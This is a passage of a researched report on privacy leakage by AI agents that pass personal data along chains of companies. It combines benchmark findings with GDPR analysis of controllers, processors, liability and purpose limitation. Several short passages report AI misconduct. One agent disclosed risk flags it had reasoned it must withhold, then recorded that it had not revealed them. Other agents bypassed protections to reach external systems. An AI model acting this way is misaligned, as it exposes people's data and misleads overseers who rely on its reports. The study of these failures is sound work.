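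Architecture matters, since an agent cannot disclose data it never received. Leakage fell when Gupta and colleagues divided the data among several agents, although largely because the agents shared less of everything. But AgentLeak's own results show that leakage also depends heavily on the model. In the same two-agent arrangement, messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. AgentCIScope also found large differences between models. Changing the framework moved the leak rates of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 8 to 11 points, while the rates for the three models that Guo and colleagues tested in OpenClaw ranged from 36.9% to 88.4%.

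Agents' focus on finishing the task explains more of the newer evidence. Sharma and colleagues gave some of their agents a prompt that stressed the importance of accomplishing the task and told them to share every necessary fact, but nothing unnecessary or private. Leakage still rose by 39% relative to agents without the prompt. The results in PiSAs also fit this explanation, since agents rarely disclosed irrelevant secrets but often included private details that seemed to help.

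An agent may overshare even when its reasoning includes the rule against it. In one refund task that Baek and colleagues reviewed, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then listed the flags in its reply and afterwards recorded that it had not revealed them. An operator who trusted that record would have believed that nothing had leaked.

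Sharma and colleagues argue that capability and leakage are "fundamentally coupled", because the models that shared more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more. Their data includes exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B shared more of the necessary facts than Qwen3 8B without reasoning (33.6% against 27.8%) and leaked slightly less (1.5% against 1.8%). Among the larger models in AgentCIScope, nearly all agents completed over 95% of tasks, but their leak rates differed by a factor of almost three.

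The remaining explanation is that agents copy the behaviour around them. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (*Got a Secret?*, 2026) simulated a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on the real site Moltbook. Each of the 2,533 agents had a private profile of an invented human owner, and together they wrote about 111,000 posts and replies over 25 simulated days. A reply revealed private data 12.8% of the time when the previous reply in the thread had done so, and 1.6% of the time when it had not.

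The researchers call this social contagion, but the comparison does not establish that one disclosure caused the next. Leak rates exceeded 16% in a community for introductions and stayed below 2% in some technical ones. A thread that invites introductions will produce several personal replies in a row even if no agent influences another. Priyanshu and colleagues also placed single agents in frozen copies of the site that contained different numbers of revealing posts. That experiment could have distinguished contagion from the effect of a thread's topic, but its main results compare models and instructions and do not show how leakage changed with exposure.

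Telling GPT-5 not to disclose private information reduced the number of its forum posts that leaked such information from 2,296 to 482, while the same instruction reduced GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. A booking request to a taxi company, however, has little in common with an open-ended forum conversation. Local norms might matter more in long exchanges between companies' agents, where earlier messages already contain personal details, but this study did not examine such exchanges.

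### What it costs to share less

Restricting what agents share can stop them from completing their tasks. In PiSAs, a single agent running Claude Fable 5.1 collected 98.7% of the facts its tasks required and made the right decision 83.3% of the time. When each employee had a separate agent and the agents contacted each other directly, they collected 67.5% of the facts and made the right decision 71.1% of the time. With GPT-6 Astra, correct decisions fell from 76.3% to 41.9%. Because every task has a solution that respects privacy, these losses came from agents that failed to ask for or pass on legitimate information.

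Gupta and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost performance by giving the agents a memory that was partly private and partly shared. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents collected 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, and they leaked less in their messages because they had less reason to ask each other for information. But the shared memory exposed facts to the wrong colleagues, which an audit of the messages alone would have missed. Without memory, 14.9% to 28.0% of the facts that an employee should not see reached that employee's agent, depending on the privacy instruction. With memory, 35.6% to 50.0% did.

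Some tasks cannot succeed unless someone reveals private data. MAGPIE, a 2025 benchmark by Juneja and colleagues, consists of 200 high-stakes negotiations among three to seven parties. Gupta and colleagues write that the parties cannot withhold their private information without sacrificing the task. Ana's assistant would face a mild version of this if it tried to get her an earlier physiotherapy appointment. The clinic might prioritize urgent cases, and the assistant could hardly argue for urgency without saying something about her knee. A fixed list of allowed fields is a poor guide here because how much to reveal depends on what the other side offers and asks.

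PAC-Bench, by Park and colleagues (2026), is closer to the relationship between the clinic and the taxi company. Two agents with different owners must work together while each follows explicit privacy constraints, which the researchers derived from an international privacy standard. Gupta and colleagues list it among several studies in which protecting privacy reduced task performance.

The loss depends on how precisely the restriction fits the task. In 50 AgentLeak scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task success dropped to between 35% and 65%. Some restraint seems to cause almost no loss. When Sharma and colleagues told their agents to consider whether each disclosure suited its context, the agents leaked less and still shared about a third of the necessary facts, as before. How much less they leaked is uncertain, because the paper's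 average does not match its figures for individual models.

A more selective filter also reduced task success less than a complete ban did. In a test of 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues removed only the fields outside the allowed set from messages and shared memory, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The researchers had already worked out which fields each task needed, an advantage Ana's clinic would lack.

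## Who is responsible at each handover

Under the GDPR, responsibility for what the clinic's assistant sends depends on each organisation's role in the chain. The UK GDPR uses the same roles.

### How the GDPR assigns roles

Most of the duties fall on the controller, which decides the "purposes and means" of processing (the why and how). For example, it must have a legal basis for using people's data and tell them how it uses that data. A processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts deciding purposes and means for itself becomes a controller for that processing, even if the contract calls it a processor.

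Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020* on controllers and processors, only the controller may decide the essential means of processing, such as which data to use, how long to keep it and who may receive it. A processor may decide practical details, the non-essential means, such as which software to run. The law firm BDK Advokati says in its commentary, *EDPB Opinion 22/2024*, that the choice of processors is also an essential means. This matters for agents because they often choose recipients as they plan a task.

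Organisations that decide purposes and means together are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree on who has which duties and to make the essence of that agreement available to the people concerned. Those people can still exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers. Joint control does not have to mean equal responsibility, according to the *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Joint control can also cover only part of what happens to the data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The EU's Court of Justice held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

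### Roles in Ana's aftercare

The clinic is the controller of Ana's record. The other roles depend on facts the example doesn't specify, so the table gives the most likely answers. It also includes two companies, not in the example, that a real clinic would probably rely on.

| Recipient | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling subagent | None of its own | The clinic runs it |
| Company hosting the clinic's language model | Processor | It handles text on the clinic's instructions |
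| Translation company | Processor | It translates for the clinic and has no purpose of its own |
| Translation company's cloud host | Sub-processor | It stores the text on the translation company's behalf |
| Taxi company | Separate controller | It decides what data it needs to run its business and how long to keep it |
| Dispatcher | The taxi company's processor, or a separate controller | It depends on whether the dispatcher only follows the taxi company's instructions |

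The AEPD starts from the roles that would apply without an agent, then adds any processing the agent causes. A service an agent consults for opening hours has no role if it cannot link the query to a user. A service that stores context about a user is a processor, even if the content it handles is not personal. When a health centre's agent sends treatment costs to a patient's insurer, both organisations are controllers, as they would be if a clerk sent the figures.

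The taxi company is a controller even though it acts at the clinic's request. The EDPB's guidelines include an almost identical example, in which a company books a taxi for an employee through a taxi service's website and gives the passenger's name. The taxi service is a controller in its own right because it designed the booking system for its own business and decides which data to collect and how long to keep it.

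The clinic therefore cannot instruct the taxi company as it can the translation company. The taxi company has its own duties under the GDPR and must satisfy the rule on purpose limitation if it wants to use Ana's data for other purposes. The clinic has to justify the handover. A request for a wheelchair-accessible car probably counts as health data, so the clinic also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, which otherwise prohibits the use of such data.

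None of the recipients is a joint controller. The clinic and the taxi company would become joint controllers, and would need an arrangement under Article 26, if they set up a patient transport service together and agreed on what data it would collect. The EDPB's guidelines make the same distinction for a travel agency, an airline and a hotel chain. They are separate controllers when the agency only sends bookings to the other two, and joint controllers if all three build a shared booking platform.

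The translation company's role is less certain if the clinic replaces Ana's name with a placeholder. After the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, one could argue that a company that can't identify her is not a processor. The clinic would be wise to sign a processor contract anyway, because it still has duties over the text and a detail left in it could identify Ana.

### When a processor brings in another processor

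Under Article 28(2), a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor (a sub-processor). The authorisation can be specific, naming the company, or general. If it is general, the processor must tell the controller before adding or replacing a sub-processor, so that the controller can object. Article 28(4) requires the processor to impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor by contract. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller.

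These rules suit a business that changes suppliers a few times a year. They are harder to follow if the translation company uses an agent that picks an outside model for each text within seconds, since the clinic would have no time to object. The translation company could solve this by getting the clinic to approve a fixed pool of models and limiting its agent to those models.

Denmark's regulator asked the EDPB how much a controller must know about its chain of processors. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (October 2024), controllers should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however low the risk. Processors should supply these details without being asked and keep them up to date. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply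 chain do controller duties extend* adds that controllers need a description of the processing, with a clear division of responsibilities.

The controller must also verify that each company in the chain offers sufficient guarantees. It can rely on what its processor reports, but the EDPB expects it to check further if the information seems incomplete or the processing is high-risk. The controller does not have to routinely request every sub-processing contract, but it makes the final decision on each sub-processor and is responsible for that decision.

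The A2A protocol lets a remote agent hide its internal workings and its calls to others. The clinic must still know who the translation company's sub-processors are, so it has to get their names another way, most obviously through the contract.

The EDPB's opinion also doesn't cover the taxi company, the hardest part of Ana's example, because it deals only with processors and their sub-processors, and the taxi company is a separate controller. The clinic can insist on learning who hosts the translation company's data, but Article 28 gives it no similar right to learn the dispatcher's name, so it would have to negotiate for that.

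### Who pays

Under Article 82, Ana can claim compensation if an infringement of the GDPR causes her damage, financial or otherwise. A controller involved in the processing is liable for that damage. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can escape liability by proving that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

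Suppose the translation company's cloud host leaves Ana's aftercare instructions on an open server, with her name in them, and a court awards her €3,000. If the clinic, the translation company and the host are all partly responsible, Ana can claim the full amount from any one of them. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. If the clinic paid Ana in full and its own share was 20%, because its assistant failed to remove her name, it could recover the remaining €2,400. It could recover the host's share from the translation company, which is liable to the clinic for the host's failures.

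A controller will find it difficult to prove that it bears no responsibility at all. In *juris* (2024), a company kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected, and blamed a staff member for not following instructions. The Court of Justice held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by blaming a person acting under its authority. An AI agent is not a person, but a clinic probably could not escape liability merely by blaming its software either.

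If the dispatcher leaks Ana's address, the clinic has a reasonable defence, provided it had a legal basis for sharing her data and sent the taxi company only what the rides required. The defence is much weaker if the clinic's assistant also explained why she needed a wheelchair, and the leaked file mentions her knee surgery as a result. The clinic's oversharing then contributed to the harm. The tests of newer models suggest that agents often overshare in this way.

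### The argument that nobody decided

Some lawyers doubt that these roles work when an agent makes the choices. The law firm Bristows asks whether the controller is then the agent's developer or the party that deployed it, and what happens if another agent built the agent or assigned its task. The argument for an accountability gap runs as follows:

1. The controller is whoever decides the purposes and essential means of the processing.
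2. The choice of who receives the data is one of the essential means.
3. When an agent picks a recipient in the middle of a task, no person or organisation makes that choice.
4. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a controller.
5. Therefore, nobody is the controller for that disclosure.

Regulators accept that an agent cannot be a controller. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, says that agents are not legal entities and should not be treated as such, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. The claim that no organisation chooses to pass on the data is weaker.

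Suppose the clinic tells its assistant to find transport for Ana, and the assistant chooses a taxi company that nobody at the clinic has heard of. The clinic still decided to use an agent for patient transport, gave it access to her record, allowed it to contact outside companies and left the choice of company open. If a receptionist had picked the same company from a directory, Ana's data would clearly still have a controller.

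The ICO and the AEPD both hold organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers don't fully control what their agents do, but says they do control whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept. The AEPD treats an agent's level of autonomy as the controller's design decision, and notes that the controller has influenced the agent's access to personal data at least by choosing that agent. Inside Privacy summarises the AEPD's position as holding the deploying organisation answerable for processing the agent carries out. The same post reports that the Dutch regulator warned in February 2026 that organisations deploying highly autonomous agents remain fully accountable under the GDPR.

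The legal scholar Ana Beduschi reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 study. According to the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she considers agents sophisticated tools that people and organisations deploy, and argues that the law should not treat them as controllers. She adds that agents may shape how data is processed, for instance by choosing methods and the order of tasks, and that this can complicate the chain of accountability and make it harder for people to enforce their rights.

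In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), a Lithuanian public health body had commissioned a Covid-19 app from a private company. The Court of Justice held that a body that helps determine the purposes and means of such an app can be a controller even if it processed no data itself and never expressly agreed to the specific processing operations. The case did not involve an AI agent, but it undermines the idea that a body must have approved each disclosure individually to be a controller.

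### Deployers, developers and freedom of action

Mason Hayes & Curran's *Rise of the (Helpful) Machines* advises developers and deployers to keep some influence over an agent's parameters so that they can show they are controllers. This might suggest that an organisation with very little influence is not a controller. That reading would create a bad incentive, because the companies that gave their agents the most freedom would have the fewest duties. The regulators' approach avoids this result by treating the grant of freedom as a decision in its own right.

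The division of responsibility between the deployer and the developer is less clear. Bristows argues that regulators and courts tend to assign control to whoever is best placed to protect people. That is often the developer, which can change the product for everyone. The firm suggests joint control as a solution, though it jokes that this avoids "having to actually answer the question".

The developer's role can often be determined from the facts. A developer that sells software for the clinic to run on its own computers has not decided to arrange anyone's aftercare, so it is unlikely to be a controller of Ana's data. If the developer runs the assistant as a service for the clinic, the AEPD would normally treat it as a processor. The case for joint control becomes stronger if the developer also decides, partly for its own reasons, which outside companies the assistant can contact.

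The argument for a responsibility gap points to a timing problem, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible. Bristows notes that, before processing starts, a controller has to inform people, find a legal basis and, if the processing is risky, assess its impact. This is difficult if the agent will work out the details later. The firm concludes that organisations may need to limit what their agents can do.

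Under the AEPD's guidance, controllers must document their data flows and identify the outside parties behind each system and each party's role. An organisation that builds its own agent can configure which services the agent may reach, and the AEPD recommends using catalogues and whitelists of services. The organisation should review each service's terms and risks, and consider whether an alternative would be better. An organisation that buys the whole agent from another company has the same obligations and must also deal with that company's chain of sub-processors. For processing with a serious impact on people, the AEPD wants evidence beyond the paperwork, such as tests and a review of incidents that other controllers have reported.

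For Ana's clinic, this could mean a list of three taxi companies, one translation company and that translation company's approved sub-processors. Someone at the clinic would choose the possible recipients before the assistant starts work. The assistant would lose some flexibility, but the clinic would know where its first handovers could go.

### The ICO's call for evidence

The ICO has not treated the allocation of roles as settled. The summary of its January 2026 report lists the difficulty of determining controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain among the new risks of agents. On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. According to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026), the 37-page call sets out the regulator's current reading of the law on six themes, including accountability. The call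 is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account in enforcement.

*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports 30 requests for evidence, five of them about accountability. One is about what developers should tell deployers so that the parties can set out who is controller and who is processor. The question is sensible because a clinic can't document its data flows if the developer doesn't explain which outside services the agent calls.

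The ICO has been firmer about whether a deployer can blame its agent. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said when the call opened that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator had also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems.

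The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) covers online advertising, where personal data already passes through many companies. It states that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work. It also finds that organisations now depend more on their suppliers for information about how data is processed. They need evidence of each supplier's data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, not just labels or contractual assurances. The report applies existing law to advertising, but the same reasoning would apply to a clinic that relies on a translation company's promise to use only approved sub-processors.

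### Where responsibility is still hard to place

A whitelist is of little help when nobody could have named the recipient in advance. Ana might need a wheelchair-accessible taxi on a Sunday, in a town where none of the clinic's three companies operates. If the new recipient is a separate controller, the clinic doesn't need a processor contract with it, so the clinic could approve "licensed taxi companies" as a category and specify which data the assistant may send them.

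The clinic must check an unknown processor's guarantees and have a contract in place before sending it Ana's data. An agent could accept a website's standard terms in seconds, but that wouldn't mean it had checked them. The AEPD also warns of agents that enter into contracts or give consent on someone's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack. It thinks agents could help monitor many suppliers' terms, though, which might make longer whitelists practical. Until that works reliably, an agent should stop and ask before using an unlisted processor.

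Long chains raise a different problem because no single organisation answers for the whole route. The clinic answers for its handover to the taxi company, and the taxi company for its handover to the dispatcher. Each may have acted reasonably on what it knew, even if together they produced a disclosure that none of them would defend. The ICO expects agent communication that humans cannot see to make it increasingly difficult to understand where processing happens. This weakens Ana's claim for compensation in practice, because she has to show an infringement and connect it to her damage, and she may not know that the dispatcher exists.

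A user's messages can also bring other people's data into the chain. Ana might tell the clinic's assistant that her daughter is in hospital and so can't drive her. The clinic then holds health data about someone who isn't its patient, and it is legally the controller of that data too. It probably didn't plan for this data when it documented its data flows, and it would struggle to justify passing it to a taxi company. The daughter has the same rights as Ana but may not know that she needs to use them.

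The roles are least clear when Ana uses an assistant on her own phone. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts people's purely personal or household activities, so Ana has no controller's duties when she asks the assistant to book a taxi. According to Recital 18, in the regulation's introductory text, the GDPR still applies to companies that, as controllers or processors, provide the means for such household processing.

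The assistant's provider could be a controller or a processor. A processor needs documented instructions from a controller, and a user like Ana is unlikely to draw up a processor contract or vet sub-processors. It makes more sense to treat the provider as a controller, at least for the matters it decides, such as what the assistant remembers and which services it can call. This fits the ICO's view that members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge to govern agents on their own, and that suppliers must ensure their systems are suitable before selling them.

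That solution doesn't work as well if Ana installs an open-source agent on her own computer, because there may be no company operating it. The company that supplies the language model still receives her messages, and the taxi company is still a controller of the data it receives. But if the agent sends the taxi company a friend's private details from Ana's email, the friend probably has no claim against Ana under the GDPR. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that the household exemption does not cover publishing personal data on the internet for an indefinite number of people. If Ana's agent posted the same details on a public forum, like those in the simulated discussion site, Ana could be the controller.

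## What becomes of the original purpose

After Ana's last ride, the taxi company still has her address, her travel times and her request for wheelchair access. European law restricts what the company may do with this data mainly through the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR.

### The two halves of the rule

Under the rule, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and anything it does with the data afterwards must not be incompatible with those purposes. Public-interest archiving, research and statistics count as compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards.

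The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) explains both halves in detail. The Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote it under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the wording of the rule has barely changed. The opinion says a controller must decide on the purpose by the time it collects the data, and describe it precisely enough to show which processing falls outside it. "Marketing purposes" and "improving users' experience" are usually too vague.

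The Working Party counts everything after collection as further processing, even storage. A new purpose is not automatically incompatible, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for the controller to weigh:

- the link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns health or criminal offences
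- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The controller can skip this test if the person consents to the new use, or if a law that meets certain conditions provides for it. The European Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR would have let a controller justify an incompatible use with almost any new legal basis, including a change to a contract's terms. The Working Party recommended deleting that provision, and the final text keeps only the exceptions for consent and legislation.

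Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller must also tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it. Telling them does not make an incompatible use lawful.

### Three uses of Ana's pickup data

The clinic collected Ana's details for her care, so it must be able to show that sending some of them to a taxi company is compatible with that purpose. The taxi company then obtains them to provide the rides. Article 6(4) does not specify whether a recipient's later uses must be compatible with its own purpose or with the clinic's. If only its own purpose counts, each new recipient could declare broad purposes and so replace the earlier limits.

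The Working Party's approach makes that harder because it depends on what a reasonable person in Ana's position would expect, not just on the controller's wording. Under this approach, the taxi company could not simply announce that it had obtained her address for "transport, analytics and marketing".

| Factor | Dispatching the car | Fraud checks | Marketing mobility aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the rides | This is the purpose itself | Close, if the check concerns these rides | Weak |
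| Context | Ana expects it | Passengers expect payment checks, but not a long-term profile | The clinic shared the data to get her to physiotherapy |
| Nature of the data | Trip details and a wheelchair request, which is probably health data | Mostly trip and payment data | The wheelchair request is what makes her a target |
| Consequences | She gets to her appointment | A false alarm could leave her without transport | She receives advertising based on her condition |
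| Safeguards | Send the dispatcher only the trip details | Delete data early and have a person review any refusal | Few would help, because the offer depends on her condition |
| Likely result | Compatible | Compatible if narrow | Incompatible without her explicit consent |

Dispatching the car resembles the Working Party's example of a shop that delivers a weekly box of vegetables. The shop can use the customer's address every week without analysing whether that use is compatible with the original purpose. However, a compatible purpose does not justify sending unnecessary data, such as Ana's phone number.

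Fraud checks are a closer case. The Article 29 Working Party discusses a bank whose terms list fraud prevention alongside financial services. It accepts that fraud prevention may be compatible or required by law, but finds the description too general to be useful. The taxi company would do better to say that it checks whether the rides drivers bill for took place. If drivers receive a supplement for wheelchair passengers, even the wheelchair request could be relevant to that check. A fraud score built from months of Ana's trips and shared with other taxi firms would be much harder to justify.

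If the taxi company suspects a crime, it may want to tell the police. Recital 50 of the GDPR treats reporting a possible crime to the competent authority as a legitimate interest, unless a binding duty of secrecy forbids it. That exception is more likely to apply to the clinic, which owes Ana medical confidentiality, than to the taxi company. A strict confidentiality clause between the two might extend it to the company.

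The Working Party gives a marketing example close to Ana's. A doctor gives his wife, who runs a travel agency, the details of recently discharged patients, and she sends them offers for "Get Well Quick" holidays. The Working Party considers this likely to be incompatible because the data is sensitive, the purpose has little to do with care and patients expect confidentiality. It adds that the agency could have left brochures in the waiting room.

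A taxi company does not have a doctor's professional duties, but it knows about the wheelchair only because a clinic told it. It could advertise mobility aids in all its cars without using anyone's data. A discount on future taxi rides would be less clear-cut. The Working Party says that a vegetable shop needs a proper assessment before it uses purchase histories to promote similar products, and that the assessment could allow or rule out that use. If Ana objects to direct marketing of any kind, Article 21 requires the company to stop.

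The taxi company must also explain its purposes to Ana, even though it got her data from the clinic. Article 14 allows up to a month for this, but the deadline comes sooner if the company contacts her or discloses the data to another recipient. Its agent might call the dispatcher within seconds of receiving the booking. The easiest solution is for the clinic to give Ana the taxi company's privacy notice before its assistant books anything, because a controller doesn't have to repeat information she already has.

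### "Arrange my aftercare"

The AEPD says that using an agent is never a purpose in itself, so replacing a secretary with an agent does not alone create a new purpose. But it lists new purposes among the possible effects of using agents. For example, an agent might store a customer's complaint in its long-term memory to handle later complaints better. The customer wanted a refund, so the organisation has to consider whether it needs to keep the data for this other use, and on what legal basis.

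Open-ended requests make such additions hard to notice. If Ana says "arrange my aftercare", she probably expects the assistant to book physiotherapy and transport. The assistant might also ask her insurer about a second course of treatment, send her measurements to three wheelchair suppliers for quotes, or message her daughter to ask who will be at home. These steps are all arguably part of aftercare, and each discloses information about her operation to someone different.

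Her request is also weak evidence of consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, and consent to the use of health data must be explicit. If she does not know that the assistant will contact wheelchair suppliers, she has not meaningfully agreed to that disclosure. The clinic may not need her consent, because Article 9 has a separate exception for providing health care. To rely on that exception, the clinic must be able to explain why each disclosure was necessary for her care.

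European guidance allows for broad tasks. The Working Party describes an "overall purpose" that covers several related operations. Processing a claim for a social benefit, for instance, includes checking the claimant's identity, testing eligibility and consulting other agencies' records. The Working Party considers it necessary to break down the overall purpose in this way to apply the right safeguards, and warns against using one broad purpose to cover operations only remotely related to it.

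An AI agent may decide on its steps after it already has the data. Webber explains in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, an analysis for privacy professionals, that an agent can easily process data for purposes that nobody communicated to the people concerned, because it breaks a goal into subtasks, reuses earlier context and combines data from several systems. Such a change of purpose may alter the legal basis for processing and require new notices or an impact assessment.

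Besides a list of permitted services, Webber recommends specifying in advance which data an agent may access and when a person must step in. A customer support agent, for example, might see only contact details and recent transactions related to the request. Ana's clinic could define aftercare as physiotherapy, transport and translation, with a short list of data for each. The assistant would then have to ask before approaching a wheelchair supplier. These limits would add some of the precision that Ana's request lacks, whether the clinic writes them as ordinary text or in machine-readable form.

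It is less clear who would write such a list for the assistant on Ana's own phone. Its provider cannot know that she will need aftercare, and a purpose such as "carrying out the user's requests" excludes very little.

### Inheriting, restating or narrowing the purpose

When an agent divides a task, one could treat the purpose of each subtask in at least three ways.

One option is **inheritance**, where every subtask takes on the user's purpose. The scheduler would process Ana's data for her aftercare because the orchestrator does. This matches the idea of an overall purpose and lets the agent adapt its plan without paperwork. But it provides almost no limit, because an agent can describe nearly any step as helpful to the goal. It also fits badly once the data reaches a separate controller such as the taxi company, whose accounting and fraud checks are not part of Ana's medical care.

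**A separate purpose for each handover.** The sender could instead record a specific reason every time, such as "to collect the patient at 9:40". The Working Party's opinion offers some support for this, since it says that each separate purpose should be specified in enough detail to judge whether the processing is lawful, and that data relevant to one purpose may be irrelevant to another. But a busy agent could produce hundreds of these statements a day, and if it writes them itself, they may only rationalise what it had already decided to send.

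Separate purposes can also drift further from the original one with each new use. Suppose the taxi company uses Ana's trip data to plan its supply of wheelchair-accessible cars, then to estimate demand in each neighbourhood, and finally to sell lists of likely customers to a mobility shop. Each use looks fairly close to the one before it, but the last has nothing to do with getting Ana to physiotherapy. Compatibility is not transitive, so comparing each use only with the previous one would miss the problem. Every recipient would have to compare its use with the original purpose, so a record of that purpose must be passed on with the data.

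**Narrowing.** A recipient could be free to restrict the purpose but never to widen it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, build a technical version of this idea for access to tools. Their system turns a user's request into a short-lived certificate that limits what the agent may do. If *u* is the request and *a* the application the agent works through, the rule is

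*P*<sub>session</sub>(*u*) ⪯ *P*<sub>static</sub>(*a*),

where *P* is a set of permissions and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". Applied to purposes along a chain, the same rule would give *P*<sub>n</sub> ⪯ … ⪯ *P*<sub>1</sub> ⪯ *P*<sub>0</sub>, where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the purpose for which the clinic collected the data.

A compound request gets a separate certificate for each step. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, the first certificate covers only finding and showing the duplicates. The system issues another for deletion once the user has chosen a record. Similarly, Ana's assistant could look for wheelchair suppliers under one permission and send her measurements only after she picks a supplier.

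The rule stops permissions from growing, but it cannot ensure that they were right to begin with. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a certificate can stay within the application's permissions and still exceed what the user asked for. In 306 trials with language models, their full system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted between 9% and 27% of the authority it should have refused, depending on the model, always as drafts that it did not carry out. Their design also depends on a trusted gateway that checks every call, and it does not ensure that an outside company will keep to the limits.

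Strict narrowing would allow less than the GDPR, which permits new uses compatible with the original purpose. The taxi company may have to keep invoices for tax purposes, regardless of what the clinic wanted. Ana's needs can also grow. If her wound became infected and she needed a taxi to the hospital, the agent would have to get wider permission from the clinic or from Ana.

The best approach depends on the recipient. Inside the clinic, subagents can share a common purpose if the clinic has defined the parts of that purpose. Narrowing the purpose suits processors, because they must follow the controller's instructions and pass the same duties to their sub-processors. A separate controller such as the taxi company needs its own purpose, but the clinic can require by contract that it use the data only for the rides and the few related purposes that the law requires or clearly allows.

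### When a processor uses the data for itself

Suppose the translation company keeps Ana's aftercare instructions and uses them to train its next translation model. The clinic asked only for a Portuguese translation, so the company has set a purpose of its own. Under Article 28(10), it becomes a controller for the training while remaining a processor for the translation.

This change gives the company more duties and does not make what it did legal. The company now needs its own legal basis, an exception that allows it to use health data, and a way to inform Ana. Article 28(10) also keeps the rules on compensation and fines in place, so the company can still be liable for ignoring the clinic's instructions.

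The result may differ if the contract mentions training. If the clinic instructs the company to adapt a model for the clinic's own translations, the company might remain a processor. But if the company's standard terms let it train models for all its customers, the company has its own purpose from the start, and the clinic has agreed to disclose patient data for that purpose. The clinic would then have to justify the disclosure, which would be hard because training a commercial model has little to do with Ana's recovery and she gave the clinic her data in confidence.

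According to the AEPD, outside services may use data they receive through an agent for purposes such as security and retraining language models. It accepts that these uses can be legitimate but expects the controller to look out for them. If a user's data was sent for translation, keeping it in a security log for a few days is much easier to connect to that purpose than using it to train a new commercial model.

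Article 28(10) does not apply to the taxi company, because it was a controller from the start. If it wanted to train a booking agent on Ana's messages, it would have to apply the compatibility test or get her consent.

### The Irish regulator's statement on training

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the Irish regulator's recent talks with global technology companies for which it is the lead EU authority. Several of them had intended to train AI models on data extracted from private messages through agents or similar personalised tools, but committed not to do so after what the regulator calls extensive engagement.

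The Data Protection Commission considers such model training a serious intrusion and says it does not comply with the GDPR. One of its concerns is for people who write to someone who uses an agent. If Ana connects her messages to an assistant, it can also access her daughter's texts about the daughter's illness, and her daughter probably doesn't know the assistant exists. The regulator reminds people that they can opt out of model training, but that is of little use to someone who doesn't know a company holds her messages.

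The position on health data is less settled. The regulator says companies may use health and other specially protected data for training only if they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use such data at all, and talks are continuing.

The statement does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which assistants the promises cover. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes the pledge as applying to training in Europe, which may leave users elsewhere without the same protection. The regulator also obtained the promises in talks, not through a formal decision with published reasoning, although it says it will take further action if necessary.

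The regulator limits the statement to model training, so an assistant that forwards a private message to a taxi company, or a provider that stores the message to personalise later answers, would not break these commitments. Such uses must still comply with the GDPR, and the regulator says it will keep examining other data protection problems that agents raise.

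## Legal rules that follow the data

Purpose limitation restricts what the taxi company may do with Ana's address, but it does little to ensure that the dispatcher observes the same limits. Lawmakers have four main ways to extend protections to later recipients. They can require permission before the data moves, make each sender pass on its duties by contract, bind the recipient directly, or hold the sender liable for what the recipient does. Most laws combine several of these. Europe's most detailed rules apply when data leaves the region, while several American and Chinese rules also apply to domestic transfers.

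### What counts as a transfer

Article 44 of the GDPR allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only if the controller and processor meet certain conditions. These conditions also cover onward transfers, in which someone passes the data on after it has gone abroad.

The GDPR does not define a transfer, so the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) supply a three-part test. A handover is a transfer if it meets all three parts:

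1. The exporter is a controller or processor, and the GDPR applies to the processing in question.
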